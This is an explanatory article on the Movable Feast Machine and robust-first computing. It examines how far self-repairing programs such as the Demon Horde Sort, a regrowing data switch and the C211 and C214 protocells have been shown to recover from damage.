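Ackley and Cannon answered this complaint with "Let's find out". They recognised that the atoms or the event window might be too small, and that the bonds between atoms might be too few or too short. Some of these limits can be adjusted, but this has drawbacks. For example, a window that reached five steps from its centre would cover 61 sites instead of 41, but about a third fewer events could run at once.

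Ulam's familiar syntax deals with the easier part of the complaint. The harder part is finding local rules that have the desired effect on the whole grid. Ackley says that writing elements is "rather less obvious" than ordinary serial programming. The DReg's few rules, for example, fit on one slide, but the balance they produce is not apparent without a calculation.

*Building 2-layer membrane in Movable Feast Machine using multiple programmable agents*, on GitHub, describes a demonstration in which three agents build, repair and enlarge a membrane two layers thick. The programmer wrote elements for general "physical laws", such as attraction and repulsion between atoms, and stored the agents' instructions as data in chains of other atoms. The first agent's program builds the other programs. When the user removes an atom from the membrane, the agents usually repair the damage, but they sometimes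 interfere with one another's work. The programmer says the exact strengths of the forces are not very important and just seem good enough. Someone other than ulam's creators could evidently use the language to build something complicated. The interference shows that agents may need further work to cooperate reliably, even when each does a useful job.

Ackley discussed the difficulties with other programmers in Future of Coding's online conversation *A pretty radical take on the future of programming*. One participant worried that everyone working at this level would have to rewrite security and reliability features for each project instead of relying on components that had matured over time. Ackley compared the set of elements to "laws of physics". He expects the set to change slowly and, in a mature system, to become part of the hardware. Programmers would then mostly build new structures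 out of existing elements.

If that happens, the elements could become the mature components that the participant wanted. But ulam would then be a language for the few specialists who write the laws, and everyone else would need another way to program. The membrane project's stored instructions are one possibility. Ackley's 2011 slides contain an earlier one, a chain of atoms that each carry 16 bits of data. One kind of atom copies the chain, and another executes its data as instructions.

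Fixed laws also limit what can spread between tiles. By the time Ackley joined the conversation, he had designed the T2 tiles to exchange atoms only with tiles that used the same laws, so a Fork Bomb could not arrive from a neighbouring tile unless the receiving tile's laws already allowed it. Researchers can still change the laws on a T2 tile, and the tile uses conventional cryptography to protect those updates. An update would take time to reach every tile of a large machine, and until it did, tiles with the old laws could not exchange atoms with tiles that had the new ones.

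## Do its programs repair themselves?

Every tile stores the code for all the elements, so damage to the grid destroys arrangements of atoms but not that code. It might leave a gap in a wire or a hole in a wall. A program repairs itself if the surviving atoms, each acting only within its own event window, restore the arrangement and the program continues its work. Ackley and others have shown several programs doing this in simulation, but the amount of damage and the care taken in measuring the recovery varied widely.

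### Wires and rings

In the 2011 abstract that High Scalability quotes, Ackley and Cannon list a self-healing wire and simple cell membranes among the machine's basic parts. In 2013, Ackley and colleagues reported simulation data on prototypes of both.

One missing atom cuts a wire, so a long wire needs constant repair. Suppose a wire of 100 atoms shares the grid with the population regulator, whose DRegs erase any given atom about once every 15,000 AEPS. The wire then loses an atom every 150 AEPS on average. If each gap takes 10 AEPS to close (an illustrative figure), the wire is unbroken about 94% of the time. A wire of 1,000 atoms with the same repair time is unbroken only about half the time, and one of 10,000 atoms almost never. Long wires can still be useful if data wait at a gap until it closes, because each item then needs only the next few atoms to be in place. But closing the gap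 doesn't restore an item the missing atom was carrying.

Membrane rings keep groups of atoms apart. A ring can confine atoms that drift one site at a time into empty sites, but it is a weak barrier against anything else. Because an event can change sites up to four steps away, an atom touching the outside of a ring one atom thick can overwrite the ring or write to sites up to three steps beyond it. A membrane protects its contents only if other programs are written not to breach it or its own atoms counter intrusions.

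### Sorting without a correct answer

The Demon Horde Sort is one of the earliest programs that Ackley's group studied. Its name refers to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules one by one. Emitters at the right end of a channel place Data atoms on the grid, each holding a random 32-bit number. Atoms called Sorters carry the Data to the left, where absorbers remove them. Small numbers should leave near the top of the channel and large ones near the bottom.

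Each Sorter remembers the last number it moved. When it meets another Data atom, it does three things:

1. It compares the new number with the remembered one.
2. It tries to move the Data atom left, and also up if the new number is smaller or down if it is larger.
3. It remembers the new number in place of the old one.

The Sorter can thus compare two numbers that were never in the same event window. Suppose a Sorter that remembers 50 meets five numbers from a stream that ranges from 0 to 100:

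| Number met | Number remembered | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | up |
| 75 | 40 | down |
| 60 | 75 | up |
| 20 | 60 | up |
| 35 | 20 | down |

The Sorter has sent 60 and 35 the wrong way. Even so, the three numbers that moved up average 40, and the two that moved down average 55.

The effect of this weak tendency adds up over many shifts. If the remembered number is a random sample from the stream, a number larger than 60% of the others moves down six times in ten. After 25 shifts, it is on average 5 rows below where it started, while a number larger than only 40% of the others is on average 5 rows above where it started. If both started in the same row, they are in the wrong order about 6% of the time. After 100 shifts, they are on average 40 rows apart and are in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time. This calculation assumes that every shift succeeds and that neither number reaches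 the edge of the channel.

It helps explain why, as Ackley reports, sorting generally improves as the channel gets longer relative to its width. The width also limits the result, because a channel 30 rows wide can separate the numbers into at most 30 grades. There is no perfect result to compare the output with, because the emitters release numbers at unpredictable times and even the largest number at a given moment is not well defined. Ackley's 2011 slides list the relation between sorting quality and data rate as a surprise, but give no figures. Crowding is one likely influence, since a Sorter cannot move a number into an occupied site without displacing something.

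The sorting program tolerates some faults very well. No single Sorter is essential. If a fault scrambles a Sorter's memory, the Sorter may send the next number the wrong way, but it then overwrites the bad value with that number. The damage is one wrong step, like a bad comparison in bubble sort. A fault in a Data atom is worse. Flipping the top bit changes the number by more than two billion, and the Sorters then carry the altered number to where it seems to belong.

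A regulator replaces lost Sorters. Ackley and Williams (2011), in *Homeostatic Architectures for Robust Spatial Computing*, redesigned sorting around this kind of self-regulation, which biologists call homeostasis. If the regulator uses the odds on Ackley's slides, it also erases Data atoms, and about 6% of the numbers that spend 1,000 AEPS in the channel disappear. A fair measure of sorting quality would have to include those losses.

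Neither Ackley's slides nor his 2016 summary compares the Demon Horde Sort with an ordinary sorting program protected by repeated comparisons. The card test made that kind of comparison, but it ran on a conventional computer and used bubble sort as the robust method. Sorting a stream also suits best-effort computing unusually well, because an item slightly out of place still has some value. The 2013 paper covers a harder case, evaluating a lambda expression, which is a formula made entirely of functions. Such a formula normally has one right answer, so a small error can make the result useless.

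### A switch that regrows

The four-port data switch took much heavier damage. It receives small packets of data and delivers each to one of four ports. Ackley calls it a toy and illustrates it with six snapshots of a simulation spread over four tiles.

The switch grows from a single "switch wall" atom. The atom's descendants build a box, insulate it with passive wall atoms and set the four ports into the wall. They then fill the inside with a routing grid of evenly spaced atoms. By 1,000 AEPS the switch was complete but had a backlog of data, and by 2,000 it was running smoothly. At 2,500 Ackley reset three of the four tiles. The switch began to reassemble itself at once, and by 3,000 AEPS it was almost repaired.

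Data travel to ports along gradients. The routing atoms near a port detect it and pass that information to other routing atoms, a process called gossiping. In the usual way of building a gradient, each atom takes the smallest distance recorded by its neighbours and adds one. The atom beside the red port would record a distance of 1 to red, its neighbour 2, the next atom 3, and so on. A packet bound for red then only has to keep moving towards smaller numbers. Each atom needs only its neighbours' distances, so a new routing atom can work out its own soon after it appears.

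Simple gradients like these have a known weakness. If a port vanishes, the atoms around it may keep calculating their distances to it from one another's outdated values, so the distances rise gradually instead of disappearing. Meanwhile, packets for that port wander. This matters less if the port soon grows back in the same place, as the ports in Ackley's switch are meant to.

Ackley describes robust-first computing as continuous construction and maintenance, which refreshes structures as needed or at a steady rate. The switch fits this description, since it responded to the loss of three tiles by building again. A conventional program usually has separate code for starting up and for recovering from a fault, and programmers may rarely test the recovery code. If the same rules handle both, every successful start is also some evidence that repair will work.

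The reset was extensive, but it was a mild kind of fault because it only erased atoms, leaving empty sites on three tiles that still worked and still had all the code. The switch could not regrow on a tile that died permanently. A tile that filled its sites with wrong atoms could be more dangerous than an empty one. For example, if a fault turned a piece of wall into something resembling a red port, the routing atoms could spread this false information, and healthy parts of the switch would send packets to the wrong place.

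Repair also restored the switch but not the packets on the three erased tiles, because the switch had no other copy of them it could use. A receiver could often notice a gap in the packets' sequence numbers and request the missing data again, but the switch does not itself put packets back in order.

A conventional switch could reload its program after a crash. On tiles that average 10 events per site per second, Ackley's switch would need 50 seconds for its 500 AEPS of healing, which is longer than many ordinary devices take to restart. But it needs no supervisor to notice the damage and order a restart, and its undamaged quarter can keep its atoms. Ackley's account has no figures for packets delivered before, during or after the reset, so readers cannot tell from it how much service that quarter provided.

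It also describes only one run. A single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a program that heals as rarely as one time in 20. Ackley would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a success rate below 95% at the same confidence level. The snapshots prove that local rules can rebuild most of a working structure, but they give little idea of how often they do so.

### A city with road signs

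Trent Small, Ackley's co-author on the 2014 artificial-life paper, worked on routing with many more destinations. Small's rules build a city of streets and buildings, and cars drive between the buildings. With gradients like those of the switch, atoms would run out of room, because even if an atom needed only four bits to record its distance from each building, 24 buildings would fill all 96 of its bits.

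Small used road signs instead. The study's abstract, which DonHopkins reproduces on Hacker News, describes several routing methods that use signs and assume no knowledge of the city's overall structure. Small reports that the methods were efficient in a variety of dense cities, and that Intersection-Canalization helped make them feasible on an architecture with limited resources. According to DonHopkins, the streets learn to direct cars to nearby destination buildings.

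This is better evidence about routing than about repair. Small compared methods across different cities, whereas the claim that the city "even repairs itself after disasters" comes from DonHopkins's description of a video. DonHopkins also writes that the city fills all available space. This helps it recover, because it can build on any district that has been emptied. It would be a problem on a machine shared with other programs, which would need some way to stop the city at their borders.

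### Protocells in a hostile environment

A shared machine needs structures with boundaries, preferably ones that can move out of the way. C211, the mobile protocell that Ackley presented in 2018, is a blob of cytoplasm atoms inside a two-layer membrane. Its designer had to coordinate the atoms' movement, even though an event window is at most nine sites across and no atom can detect both sides of a cell 40 sites wide. If the atoms on the left moved left while those on the right moved right, the cell would tear.

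The atoms in C211's cytoplasm settle such questions by relaying information. Each atom can pass information to others within its window, at most four sites away, so it takes at least ten events for information to cross a cell of that width. The cytoplasm has no fixed shape or density, and the membrane adapts as the cytoplasm moves. The cell can also split in two or fuse with another.

The membrane stores no data. Its atoms coordinate by stigmergy, each responding to the arrangement left by earlier actions, as ants respond to a scent trail. Its two layers differ, which can help nearby atoms distinguish the inside from the outside. Storing no data makes the membrane well suited to repair, because a replacement atom has no lost memory to recover and a fault cannot leave an atom with a false memory. The cytoplasm keeps internal state, which a fault can corrupt, and gossip can spread a wrong message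 as readily as a right one.

The best measurement of survival is for C211's successor, C214. In *Building a survivable protocell for a corrosive digital environment*, Ackley (2019) put C214 in surroundings that he describes as "deliberately destructive" though "not literally malicious". C214 has better self-repair than C211 and several layers of active defence. Its membrane's median survival time was more than ten times as long as C211's.

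A median requires repeated trials, so this result is much stronger evidence than a set of snapshots. If the risk of failure doesn't change with a membrane's age, fewer than 7% of the C214 membranes fail in the time it takes half of the C211 membranes to fail. But half of the C214 membranes still fail by their own median time, so a program that has to last indefinitely would need cells that reproduce before they fail as well as repair themselves.

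The comparison is also between two of Ackley's own designs, so it shows that he learned to build tougher membranes, but not how either cell compares with conventional fault tolerance, such as keeping three copies of some data and voting. Whether the cells are useful remains an open question, since a surviving membrane has not yet computed anything. Ackley presents C214's new grid-based cytoplasm as a potentially more stable environment for later layers of software.

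The destructive environment makes the tests more relevant to the security claim, because C214 has to withstand continuing damage rather than a single reset. But an attacker who had read C214's code could do more damage, for example by writing atoms that imitate its membrane.

### Other programmers' attempts

The membrane project on GitHub gives some outside evidence of repair, but its programmer does not count how often the agents succeed. Removing one atom is also much lighter damage than resetting three tiles.

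The project differs from C211 in that its agents depend on instructions stored in a loop of atoms inside the membrane. The reported repairs are only to the membrane. If a fault changed an instruction in the loop, the agents could carry out the altered instruction as they would the original, so the loop would need its own protection, such as a second copy.

In 2018, Walpole began *MFM.rocks*, a version of the machine's model rebuilt from scratch in JavaScript and TypeScript that runs in a browser. By March 2022 it included creatures such as Mosquito, Bird and Swamp. An independent programmer could evidently reproduce the model, which makes it less likely that its general behaviour depends on a quirk of Ackley's simulator. But Walpole ran new experiments and did not repeat the tests of the switch or the protocells.

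Another programmer, TodePond, took inspiration from robust-first computing for Cellpond, a program in which users can split and merge the cells of a grid. Splitting a cell uses extra memory, so Cellpond eventually runs out and crashes. The Movable Feast Machine avoids this because every site has a fixed number of bits, and a program that needs more memory has to spread over more sites. One remedy TodePond proposes is to take the space for each new cell from a random place elsewhere on the grid, which would also force programs to cope with more damage.

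Moreno, who proposed starting with existing clusters, has pursued best-effort computing on conventional machines. The project page *Harnessing Best-Effort Computing to Enable Dynamic Artificial Life Simulations at Scale* lists a 2022 paper whose finding, according to its title, is that best-effort communication improves performance and scales robustly on conventional hardware. This supports Ackley's view that a large machine can benefit from giving up some guarantees. But the finding is about communication between processors, and it doesn't show whether a program can rebuild itself after losing some of them.
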